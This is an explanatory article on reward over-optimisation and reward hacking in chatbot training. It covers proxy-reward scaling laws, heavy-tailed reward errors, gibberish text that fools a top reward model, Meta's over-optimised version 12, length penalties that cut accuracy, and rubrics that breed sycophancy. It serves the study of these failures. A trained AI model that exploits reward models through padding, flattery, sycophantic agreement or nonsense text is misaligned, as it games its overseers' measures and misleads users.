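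Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* reports that SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, and that Cursor and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, have built the models Grok 4.5 and 4.6 together. The product was renamed Grok Build in November 2026, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

Alibaba also learns from the users of its coding product, Qoder. Alibaba Cloud describes a log that groups the suggestions users accepted and rejected in the same context. If the model suggests `getName()` and the programmer changes it to `getDisplayName()`, the log contains the name the programmer wanted as well as the rejection, whereas Tab's reward of −0.25 shows only that the suggestion was unwelcome. In a company announcement carried in Mammoth Times' *Alibaba launches a large model trained inside a coding platform* (2026), Alibaba says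 it trained a whole model, Qwen-Coder-Qoder, inside the live product on feedback from real software projects. This is marketing, and weaker evidence than Cursor's account, which includes test results and failures.

Longer tasks will make short training cycles harder to run. Users currently react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and hear from the user only every few hours or less. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. But a single verdict on hundreds of steps doesn't show which step was at fault, and a five-hour cycle can't use a verdict that arrives the next day. Cassano expects that Cursor will have to lengthen its cycle again after working to shorten it.

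## Why the optimiser outruns a smooth learned reward

Cursor's live training gets only one user reaction per request. Developers who want to compare many answers to the same message rely on a reward model to score them, so training depends on how accurate those scores are for answers unlike any in the log.

### What the reward model fills in

Nie and colleagues describe training Meta's character chatbots as climbing a landscape whose height is user engagement. Meta can measure the height only by releasing a version and counting what users do, which gives one number for the whole version and doesn't show which answers to change. Engagement is also non-differentiable, so Meta can't calculate from it how a small change in the weights would raise or lower it. Meta therefore collects reactions to the current version, trains reward models to estimate the heights nearby, and adjusts the chatbot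 to increase the estimated height. This assumes that the landscape is "reasonably smooth", so that similar answers get similar reactions.

A user either replies or doesn't, but a reward model turns many such reactions into a score that changes gradually as the answer changes. If the chatbot writes eight new answers to Petra's request for nut-free dinners, the log has no reaction to any of them. The reward model might score them between 0.58 and 0.64, and reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring ones slightly more likely. Nie and colleagues call these rewards differentiable, but the reinforcement learning methods they use need only the score of each answer. The optimiser benefits because every answer gets a score and small improvements raise it.

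However, the reward model also scores answers far from any in its data. Suppose that Petra's chatbot has only written answers of 100 to 300 words. Users replied to 62% of the 100-word answers, 73% of the 200-word ones and 82% of the 300-word ones. A classifier that continues this pattern predicts a reply to 95% of 600-word answers. Nobody has received one, and users might well give up halfway through. But the predicted reward keeps rising smoothly past 300 words, with no sign of where the data ends, so the optimiser keeps making the answers longer.

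### How selection favours the errors

A reward model's errors do no harm if they are the same for every answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model whose score is always the true quality plus a constant. The ranking is still correct, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one. Errors matter when they are larger for some answers than for others, because the optimiser then favours the answers that the reward model overrates.

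*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example. A chatbot can give three answers to a message, and the reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature:

| Answer | How often the chatbot writes it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

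In a test on the chatbot's ordinary answers, this reward would look useful. It ranks A above B, and C hardly ever comes up. But C has the highest reward and the lowest quality, and best-of-N makes it more common as N grows:

| N | Chance that the user gets C | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

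With four candidates, quality improves because at least one is usually A. When there are 100, at least one is usually C, and the user gets a much worse answer than without the reward model, even though the average reward has risen throughout.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in training. Early on, a high reward goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the chatbot towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

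### The over-optimisation curves

Tracking this with people would be expensive, because they would have to judge new answers at many points during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and checked the gold reward along the way.

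The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well. In both, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original:

best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

α sets how steep the gain is at first, and β sets how quickly the returns diminish. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β.

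Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.1 in the best-of-N formula. The gain is then d − 0.1d², which peaks where its slope, 1 − 0.2d, reaches zero. That happens at d = 5. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy's score eventually grew roughly in line with *d*, so this table simply adds one point to it for each unit of *d*:

| d | KL divergence | True gain | Gain according to the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
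| 3 | 9 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.1 | 7 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

At d = 5 the proxy shows twice the real improvement. Beyond that point quality falls as the score rises, and at d = 10 the chatbot is no better than when it started. A developer who looked only at the proxy would see steady progress.

The constants here make the arithmetic easy but aren't realistic. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, and *d* is its square root, so choosing among four answers gives *d* = 0.8. Reaching *d* = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per message. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, or *d* ≈ 3.2, so any decline they measured with best-of-N began well before *d* = 5.

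Reinforcement learning moves the chatbot much further, because each step starts from where the previous one ended. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, its formula peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36, and the gain falls back to zero at d = 7.4. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than the other method to achieve the same improvement, and also to do the same damage, so the same KL divergence doesn't imply the same effect for both. When the team compared the methods by proxy score instead, their curves looked much more alike.

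Gao and colleagues separate random noise from errors on answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise that varies as much as the quality does, and both follow a normal distribution, then only half of each extra point is real. This slows improvement but never reverses it, so the team mainly blames the second kind of error for the fall. As an example, they mention having seen optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

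The reinforcement learning formula also suggests that fresh data helps. If a developer covers the same distance *d* in *k* rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the predicted gain rises by β × d × log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, one round gives a gain of 1.2 and four rounds give 4.0. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Fresh data also does not change the noise problem.

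Gao and colleagues expected a larger chatbot to exploit the proxy faster, but it didn't. A 6-billion-parameter chatbot started out better than one with 1.2 billion and had less to gain, yet both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This doesn't fit easily with Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they didn't think either model was capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model. They advise against extrapolating their curves to systems that are.

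The curves also leave out a major risk of training on implicit feedback, which is that users' reactions may not reflect what is good for them. The gold reward model both supplied the labels and judged the result, so the experiment measured only how far a proxy diverges from its labeller. A chatbot trained on users' reactions can go wrong in that way too, if the reward model mispredicts the reactions. But if training makes people talk to a chatbot for longer and leaves them worse off, a curve that uses engagement as the truth will still rise.

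### What later work confirms and corrects

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers. Correcting for answer length during training didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

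Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a chatbot can safely move for a given amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not worked out. A 70-billion-parameter reward model played the part of the users, and the team trained proxies with up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

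√( min( log M, K ) )

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. While *K* is below log M, moving further helps. Above it, the data can't show which of the newly reachable answers are better, and more optimisation risks making things worse. To double the safe distance a developer has to square the amount of data, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a million.

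Chai's results look similar, since each tenfold increase in data added about the same amount to conversation length. Aouad and colleagues' tests clearly rule out gains that grow in proportion to *M* or its square root. They are less decisive about the exact formula, because a plain logarithm of *M* fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. A version with deliberately noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones, showed the same trend with a slightly looser fit. However, the tests used no human judgements, and they selected or reweighted answers from an existing model rather than training a chatbot.

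*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work from 2025 that found the rise-then-fall curve and three other patterns: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Developers may therefore not get the safe early phase they expect.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an apparently immediate decline in the accuracy of a model trained to answer legal questions. The model was trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. Between steps 15 and 45, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 questions held back from training fell from 50% to 33%. After all 476 steps, 141 of the answers to 320 test questions had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers were also 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

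At step 45, accuracy had already dropped by a third, but the logged KL divergence, the usual warning sign, was only 0.007. The chatbot may have changed more than this low value implies, because GRPO software often logs KL per token, and 0.007 per token adds up to about 2 over a 300-token answer.

### Where a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty keeps the chatbot's answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, changing the penalty's strength didn't change how much gold reward the chatbot got at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty only made the chatbot stop moving away sooner, which had the same effect on gold reward as ending training early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

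*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a penalty limits how far the chatbot can move, and so how much damage the reward can do, but "does not repair the proxy itself". Within that limit, training still maximises the same faulty score. If Petra's chatbot can't reach 600 words, it will drift towards the longest answers the penalty allows.

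Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that under some conditions the penalty doesn't even limit the damage. What matters is how quickly large errors in the reward become rare. Suppose that the reference model writes an answer with a wrongly high score of *t* once in every t² attempts, and that all its other answers score about 0. The trained chatbot could then do this:

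| Score of the faulty answer | Reference model writes it | Trained chatbot writes it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | once in 10,000 answers | 10% of the time | 10 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | once in a million | 1% of the time | 10 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | once in 100 million | 0.1% of the time | 10 | 0.01 |

The gain in reward stays the same while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The chatbot in the last row answers normally 99.9% of the time, and its higher reward does not benefit users. Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed, because extreme values are not rare enough to prevent this. With light-tailed errors, each extra point makes an answer rarer by at least a constant factor, so a bigger reward always comes with a bigger KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, loosening the penalty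 leads to better and better answers, though they accept that errors are probably related to quality in practice.

Training would also have to find the faulty answers, and Kwa and colleagues don't claim that it usually would. They tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. Searching for text that scored highly on one of them, Starling, raised the score only modestly, from an average of 0.33 to 2.24. A chatbot that used this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain roughly 0.02 in average reward.

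Developers who train on implicit feedback can avoid heavy tails by using a bounded reward, such as a classifier's predicted probability that the user will reply. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out this kind of failure. A reward based on the raw number of messages has no upper limit, and a few conversations run very long. But a bound doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation. BlenderBot's reply classifier was bounded, yet crowdworkers liked the answers it picked no better than the usual ones.

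*ARMOR* (2026) examined KL penalties in the phase of training where over-optimisation appears, measuring the distance from the best version of the model so far instead of from the original. A very strong penalty held back all changes, including useful ones, and no setting kept training stable while steadily improving the model.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to avoid errors in the learned reward without keeping the chatbot near its starting point. They argue that reward hacks often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer produces a large change in the score. If true quality changes gradually, such a peak must be an error. In one run, they trained a small model on school maths problems, with another language model as the judge. The reward's gradient, which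 measures its steepness, rose sharply just as the model began to fool the judge and its real performance collapsed. Penalising steepness prevented the collapse, and it worked better than a KL penalty across their experiments.

But the team acknowledges that this method doesn't deal with flat regions where the reward is wrong, and user feedback is likely to produce such regions. Meta's thumbs-up classifier scored compliments higher in general, so its error was a gentle slope over a wide area, not a sharp peak. A smooth reward makes an error like this harder to notice because nothing in the score looks unusual.

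### Meaningless text that beats GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, set out to find text that no human would rate highly but a reward model would. Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter model called Skywork-Reward-V2, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They had a language model write an ordinary answer and then replaced each of its tokens with another according to a fixed table, which turned the answer into nonsense. The reward model scored the nonsense, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to raise the score. They used two replacement tables, one that read the token numbers with a different model's vocabulary and one that shuffled the vocabulary at random. They compared the results with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts:

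| Text | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | n/a |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Nonsense after training, different vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Nonsense after training, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% |

The reward model gave random tokens very low scores, so it can identify most nonsense. The high scores go to particular patterns that random sampling almost never produces, and the optimiser found them using only the scores. A reward model can therefore do well on a benchmark of ordinary answers and still fail in training, where the optimiser searches for the answers on which the model is most wrong.

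Kwa and colleagues searched with a different method and found little, and this result also makes their finding less reassuring. It doesn't contradict their theory, because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often an untrained model would write such text, and they switched the KL penalty off. A commercial chatbot starts from fluent language and its developer would notice gibberish at once, so readable faults such as padding and flattery are much more likely to get through. Zhang and colleagues tested models trained on preferences, but classifiers of users' reactions work in much the same way, and there is little reason to expect them to be harder to exploit.

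### Meta's version 12

Meta has published a case of over-optimisation in a released product. Before releasing a new version of its character chatbot, Meta calculates a reward-model win rate, the share of prompts for which the reward model scores the new version's reply above the old version's. It tracks separate win rates for conversations with ordinary users and for internal traffic, which includes test chats by its researchers and contractors. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%.

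By the reward model's scores, version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% against the old replies on user traffic, the highest of any release, but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In the week-long A/B test against the previous version, engagement breadth rose by 0.05% and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Version 11 had raised them by 4.47% and 18.2%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had overfitted to the user traffic used to train the reward model, pushing the chatbot into regions where the reward model was unreliable. As a result, the score rose but engagement didn't. They now treat an unusually high win rate, or a large gap between the two rates, as a warning. They set a limit of 65% and call 60% ideal. Elsewhere in the report, they say that using user signals only to select training examples kept win rates below 70%. These figures may be consistent, since the 65% limit applies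 to releases in general, but the report doesn't give a single safe threshold.

Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the stricter limit, and engagement rose again. That is encouraging but weak evidence for the exact figure. Only one of the eight public versions failed, and a limit of 68% would have separated it from the other seven equally well. The right limit probably also depends on the reward model. A more accurate one could justify a higher win rate, because more of the predicted improvement would be real.

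Other changes may also have contributed. Emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12, and Meta then adjusted its annotation guidelines and training data, so the win-rate limit wasn't the only difference in the later versions. Emojis alone can't explain the failure, since engagement rose strongly with version 11. The reward model may not have caused the rise in emojis either. In a separate experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, and the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Version 12 also faced a harder test than most releases because it had to beat version 11, which had just made a very large improvement.

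The case shows that a learned reward can rise sharply in a real product while the behaviour it should predict stays flat or gets worse. Comparing win rates on two kinds of traffic can reveal the problem before release, if the developer knows to look for a gap. But Meta recognised version 12 as a failure because engagement fell. A version that flattered users, kept its win rate at 60% and raised engagement would have passed all these checks.

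## Why a more detailed reward often moves the problem

A developer who finds a fault in a reward usually wants to add a term that corrects it. They can subtract points for length if the chatbot writes too much, or add points for completeness if it asks too many questions. But each new term is another measurement with its own errors, and the optimiser will exploit any errors that raise the total score.

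### Sharp and smooth rewards

A sharp reward pays only for exactly the right outcome. For Petra's request, it could be 1 if the answer contains five different dinners without nuts, and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is hard to cheat but also hard to learn from. Suppose that early in training each dinner has a 25% chance of being safe. All five are then safe only about once in 1,024 answers. GRPO turns the rewards of a group of answers into advantages:

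advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a small constant)

With eight answers per group, only 0.8% of groups contain a perfect one. In the rest, every answer scores 0 and every advantage is 0, so the chatbot learns nothing from them.

A smooth reward could instead give 0.2 points for each safe dinner. Almost every group would then contain better and worse answers, and the chatbot could improve one dinner at a time. But it could also collect the partial credit in ways the developer didn't intend. Five versions of the same omelette would earn full marks. Four safe dinners and a walnut pesto would earn 0.8, although the pesto could put the guest in hospital. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known case from a racing game, in which a boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of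 following the track.

### Repairing a re-roll penalty

An invented example shows how this can happen with implicit feedback. Suppose the chatbot can give Petra a full answer with five recipes, ask whether the guest also reacts to peanuts, or give a vague answer, naming five popular dishes and confidently claiming that all of them are easy to make without nuts. Users re-roll 5% of the clarifying questions, 10% of the vague answers and 20% of the full answers, which contain the most to dislike.

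If the developer subtracts one point per re-roll, the question gets the highest average reward, and training teaches the chatbot to ask questions all the time. Composer's clarifying questions were a similar problem. The developer then trains a classifier to score how complete each answer is, from 0 to 1, and uses this score *c* in a second term:

reward = −(re-roll rate) − 0.3 × (1 − c)

| Answer | Re-roll rate | Completeness score *c* | Reward from re-rolls alone | Reward with both terms |
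|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 20% | 0.90 | −0.20 | −0.230 |
| Clarifying question | 5% | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.320 |
| Vague answer | 10% | 0.95 | −0.10 | −0.115 |

The new term puts the question last, as the developer intended, but the vague answer now ranks first. The classifier gave it 0.95 because it mentions everything Petra asked for. With a more accurate score of 0.3, the vague answer's reward would have been −0.31 and the full answer would have ranked first.

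Changing the weight of 0.3 can't fix this. The vague answer does better than the full one on both terms, so it gets a higher reward whatever the weight. If the weight is below about 0.06, the question gets the highest reward again.

The developer could add a third term, −0.2 × (1 − s), where *s* measures how specific the answer is. If the full answer scores 0.9 for specificity and the vague one 0.3, their totals are −0.250 and −0.255, so the full answer narrowly wins. But the chatbot might also write five precise recipes, one of which uses shop-bought pesto that contains cashews. Few users would notice. With a re-roll rate of 12% and scores of 0.95 for both completeness and specificity, this answer's total is −0.145, the highest of all. The dangerous recipe is much harder to spot in the log than the annoying question it replaced.

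### Extra reward that leaves the ranking unchanged

Some kinds of extra reward can guide training without changing which behaviour is best. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this for a method known as potential-based shaping. The developer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which estimates how promising each situation is. Moving from situation *s* to situation *s′* then earns an extra

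γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor, equal to 1 or slightly less, that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole episode, the potentials of all the situations in between cancel out. If the potential at the end is zero, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(first situation), whatever the policy did. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

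In the boat race, the potential could be the distance the boat has covered along the track. With γ = 1, a boat that goes in a circle gains nothing, because it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. The guarantee requires that the potential depend only on the situation and that training count rewards through to the end of the episode. Shaping also preserves the original reward's mistakes, so if re-rolls alone favour the clarifying question, it won't change that.

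In chat, the guarantee helps less than it might seem. Most systems train one reply at a time, so the starting situation is the conversation so far and the episode ends with the reply. The extra reward is then −Φ(conversation so far), which is the same for every reply the chatbot could write. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that potential-based shaping in this setting only shifts the reward by an amount that depends on the prompt. This does no harm, but it doesn't help the chatbot choose between replies. A completeness term does help it choose, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

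Shaping could do more if developers trained on whole conversations. Suppose the potential is an estimate of the user's mood, which falls from 0.6 to 0.2 after a bad answer and rises to 0.7 after an apology. With γ = 1, the extra rewards are −0.4 and +0.5, which add up to +0.1, the same as if the mood had risen directly from 0.6 to 0.7. A reward that counted only improvements would give the chatbot 0.5 for annoying the user and then apologising. The developer would also have to set the potential to zero at the end of the conversation, or the user's final mood would become part of the goal.

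### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked when a developer can raise a proxy without any risk of making the true reward worse. They define two rewards as hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here *J* is a policy's average total reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. The main result is that when the developer allows every possible policy, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

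This matters for chatbots because they do choose their answers at random, with probabilities set by training. Suppose that a chatbot can give answers with a true quality of 0.95, 0.55 or 0.45, and that the proxy pays 1 for any quality above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The proxy never scores a worse answer above a better one. But compare two chatbots:

| Chatbot | Average true quality | Average proxy reward |
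|---|---|---|
| Gives the 0.95 answer half the time and the 0.45 answer half the time | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Always gives the 0.55 answer | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Moving from the first chatbot to the second doubles the proxy reward but lowers the quality. Skalse and colleagues use a similar example, in which the true reward is shaped like a smooth hill and the proxy like a step. A sharper reward can therefore still be hacked.

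Unhackable proxies are possible when the developer considers only a finite set of policies. In another of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores better than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. Adding 1 point for the bedroom makes the proxy unhackable. But if the owner then adds the kitchen and mistakenly makes it worth 3 points, the proxy is hackable again, because cleaning the kitchen alone scores better than cleaning the other two rooms.

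Leaving details out is also dangerous. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, under certain assumptions, a proxy that ignores some of what people care about can lead to arbitrarily bad results. In their robot example, leaving details out is safe as long as together they matter no more than any single detail the proxy includes. A chatbot developer can't easily check this, because nobody knows how much every detail of a good answer matters.

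Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards may be better treated as aids to training than as goals to maximise. They acknowledge that their definition is conservative, since it counts a reward as hackable if any change in behaviour would raise it while lowering the true reward, whether or not training would find that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this too restrictive and argues that a good definition should count training as hacking only when the true reward falls below a set threshold. That is more useful to a developer, because a re-roll penalty is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but a moderate amount of training on it may still improve the chatbot.

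### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens when a developer removes a known bias from a reward. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with GRPO and a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues fooled with nonsense. Reward models often favour long answers, so they subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

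They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated each run four times. The results changed as follows:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the chatbot expressed in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer expressed more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

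Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Training without the penalty didn't change the chatbot's confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because removing one bias directs the optimisation towards another.

A likely mechanism is that caveats take up words. A standard formula for training with a KL penalty shows how this works. At the optimum, the chatbot gives an answer a probability in proportion to

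(reference model's probability) × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose that a careful answer of 200 tokens scores 5 and a blunt one of 100 tokens scores 4. If both are equally likely at first and β = 1, training makes the careful answer appear 73% of the time. With a penalty of 2 points per 100 tokens, their rewards become 1 and 2, and the careful answer appears 27% of the time. The developer wanted to remove padding but removed the caveats as well.

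The same formula shows that a new term can affect more than the feature it targets. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In the example without a length penalty, doubling would raise the careful answer's share from 73% to 88%, although the two answers would still rank in the same order. Adding or removing a term usually changes the scale of the reward, so it can also change how strongly training optimises for everything else.

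The experiment used one small chatbot and one reward model. Expressed confidence rose by only 4 points while trivia accuracy fell by 15, so overconfidence may not explain the whole drop, and shorter answers may have hurt accuracy in other ways. Even so, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty worked.

### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

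Developers usually check a repaired reward on a fixed set of answers, for example by measuring how often it scores the better of two answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't reliably distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. They construct four starting chatbots with the same reward model, the same repair and the same test results. After training, the repair works for the first chatbot, works but has side effects for the second, moves the bias in the third and overcorrects in the fourth. The test can't predict these differences because a fixed set of answers doesn't show which answers each chatbot will write after training.

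A developer can distinguish these outcomes by training a chatbot on the repaired reward, or using best-of-N, and then measuring the quality of the new answers along with other features such as confidence:

| True quality after training | Other features stay the same | Other features change |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias moved elsewhere |
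| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias moved elsewhere, with harm |

But this requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which developers who rely on implicit feedback usually lack. It also detects changes only in the features they chose to measure.

The team also tested two published repairs on five reward models. One cut the overall correlation between reward and length on a set of general requests from 0.316 to 0.037. However, among answers to the same request, the four newest models then scored shorter answers higher, and three of them favoured shorter answers more strongly than they had originally favoured longer ones. On maths problems, all five favoured longer answers. The overall correlation was close to zero partly because it combined biases that differed between and within requests. When the team used the repaired models to choose answers, quality on the general requests improved in two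 cases and got worse in two others, and accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points in one.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out side effects. Twelve showed better quality after training or selection, and five showed a decline in at least one setting, including the two that the team retested. This suggests that repairs often help, but that developers rarely check what else has changed.

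### Emojis hidden from the reward model

Removing a feature from the reward completely doesn't always work either. In Meta's emoji test, the number of emojis per reply more than doubled even though the reward model's input didn't include them.

Nie and colleagues attribute the increase in emojis to copying from earlier messages. The reward model may instead have given higher scores to cheerful wording, which was still in its input, and training towards that wording may have increased emojis too. The published test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't include a comparison in which emojis were left in the reward model's input, so hiding them may have slowed the increase.

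Meta responded by changing the data as well as the reward. It now uses a program to remove repeated phrases and fix formatting in training conversations, which helped to cut repetitive phrases such as "OMG" by 60% in live traffic. Adding more emoji penalties would not have addressed the copying. Meta also tracks length, formatting and emoji use after each training stage, and checks whether these features are more common in the replies that annotators prefer or that the reward models select.

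### Written rubrics

Developers can also make a reward more detailed by writing a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to score answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether rubrics for desirable qualities can also encourage sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The request didn't mention agreeing with users, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric favoured answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured those that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

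For each value, the team trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with the rubric and another with a rubric that prioritised the opposite. They then sent each copy 3,328 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, and another language model judged the answers. This is how often the chatbots agreed when they should have challenged the user:

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
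| Emphasises the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasises its opposite | 36.93% |

Optimisation amplified a side effect of the rubrics' wording. The gap between the first and last rows grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. By then, it was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

These results probably overstate the risk from a typical rubric, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately chose values that made the judge favour sycophantic answers. When they tried 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The effect was also small compared with the 37.89% rate of inappropriate agreement with a neutral judge. The experiment shows that a rubric can introduce an unwanted incentive, but not how often this happens in commercial products. The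 main measures also cover only agreement, so they don't show whether the opposite rubrics made the chatbots needlessly harsh.

### Where more detail helped

Extra reward terms work best when they measure a fault that a program can reliably detect. Cursor could count broken tool calls as failures because its software could detect invalid calls. Meta's chatbot sometimes repeated itself until it reached the maximum length. Nie and colleagues added a penalty for long responses, identified prompts that triggered the loops and changed how part of the training handled the token that ends a reply. Together, these changes reduced looping in live traffic by 57.8%. Nie and colleagues don't report how much the penalty contributed, or whether it made the chatbot more overconfident.

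Detail can also help when a sharp reward is too easy to earn by luck. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied reward models that write a critique of two answers and then choose the better one. Developers usually reward such models for making the same choice as a human. But with only two options, a model can often choose correctly for bad reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where it made the right choice, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%. The team at Alibaba therefore also compared each critique with one written by a person:

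- badly formatted output: −1
- wrong choice: 0
- right choice: 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 if the critique is similar enough to the human one

This reward worked better than rewarding the choice alone for both models tested. Because the bonus applies only after a correct choice, a good-looking critique can't make up for a wrong choice, whereas in the re-roll example a high completeness score could make up for a poor answer.

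The choice of similarity measure mattered too. The team tested several on 49 examples, and the most accurate, by only one example, was recall, which counts how many of the human's points appear in the model's critique. They rejected it partly because it tended to cause reward hacking in training. This is probably because a model can raise its recall by listing every criticism it can think of. They chose a measure that also takes account of unnecessary points.

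Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, offer a more systematic way to add detail. They keep the developer's original reward and learn a correction *g* from people's preferences:

repaired reward = original reward + g

They first train a policy on the original reward, then ask whether its result is better than one from a trusted reference policy. When the original reward ranks the pair correctly, training keeps *g* close to zero. When it ranks them wrongly, training mainly lowers the score of the worse result. They then train the policy on the repaired reward and repeat the process.

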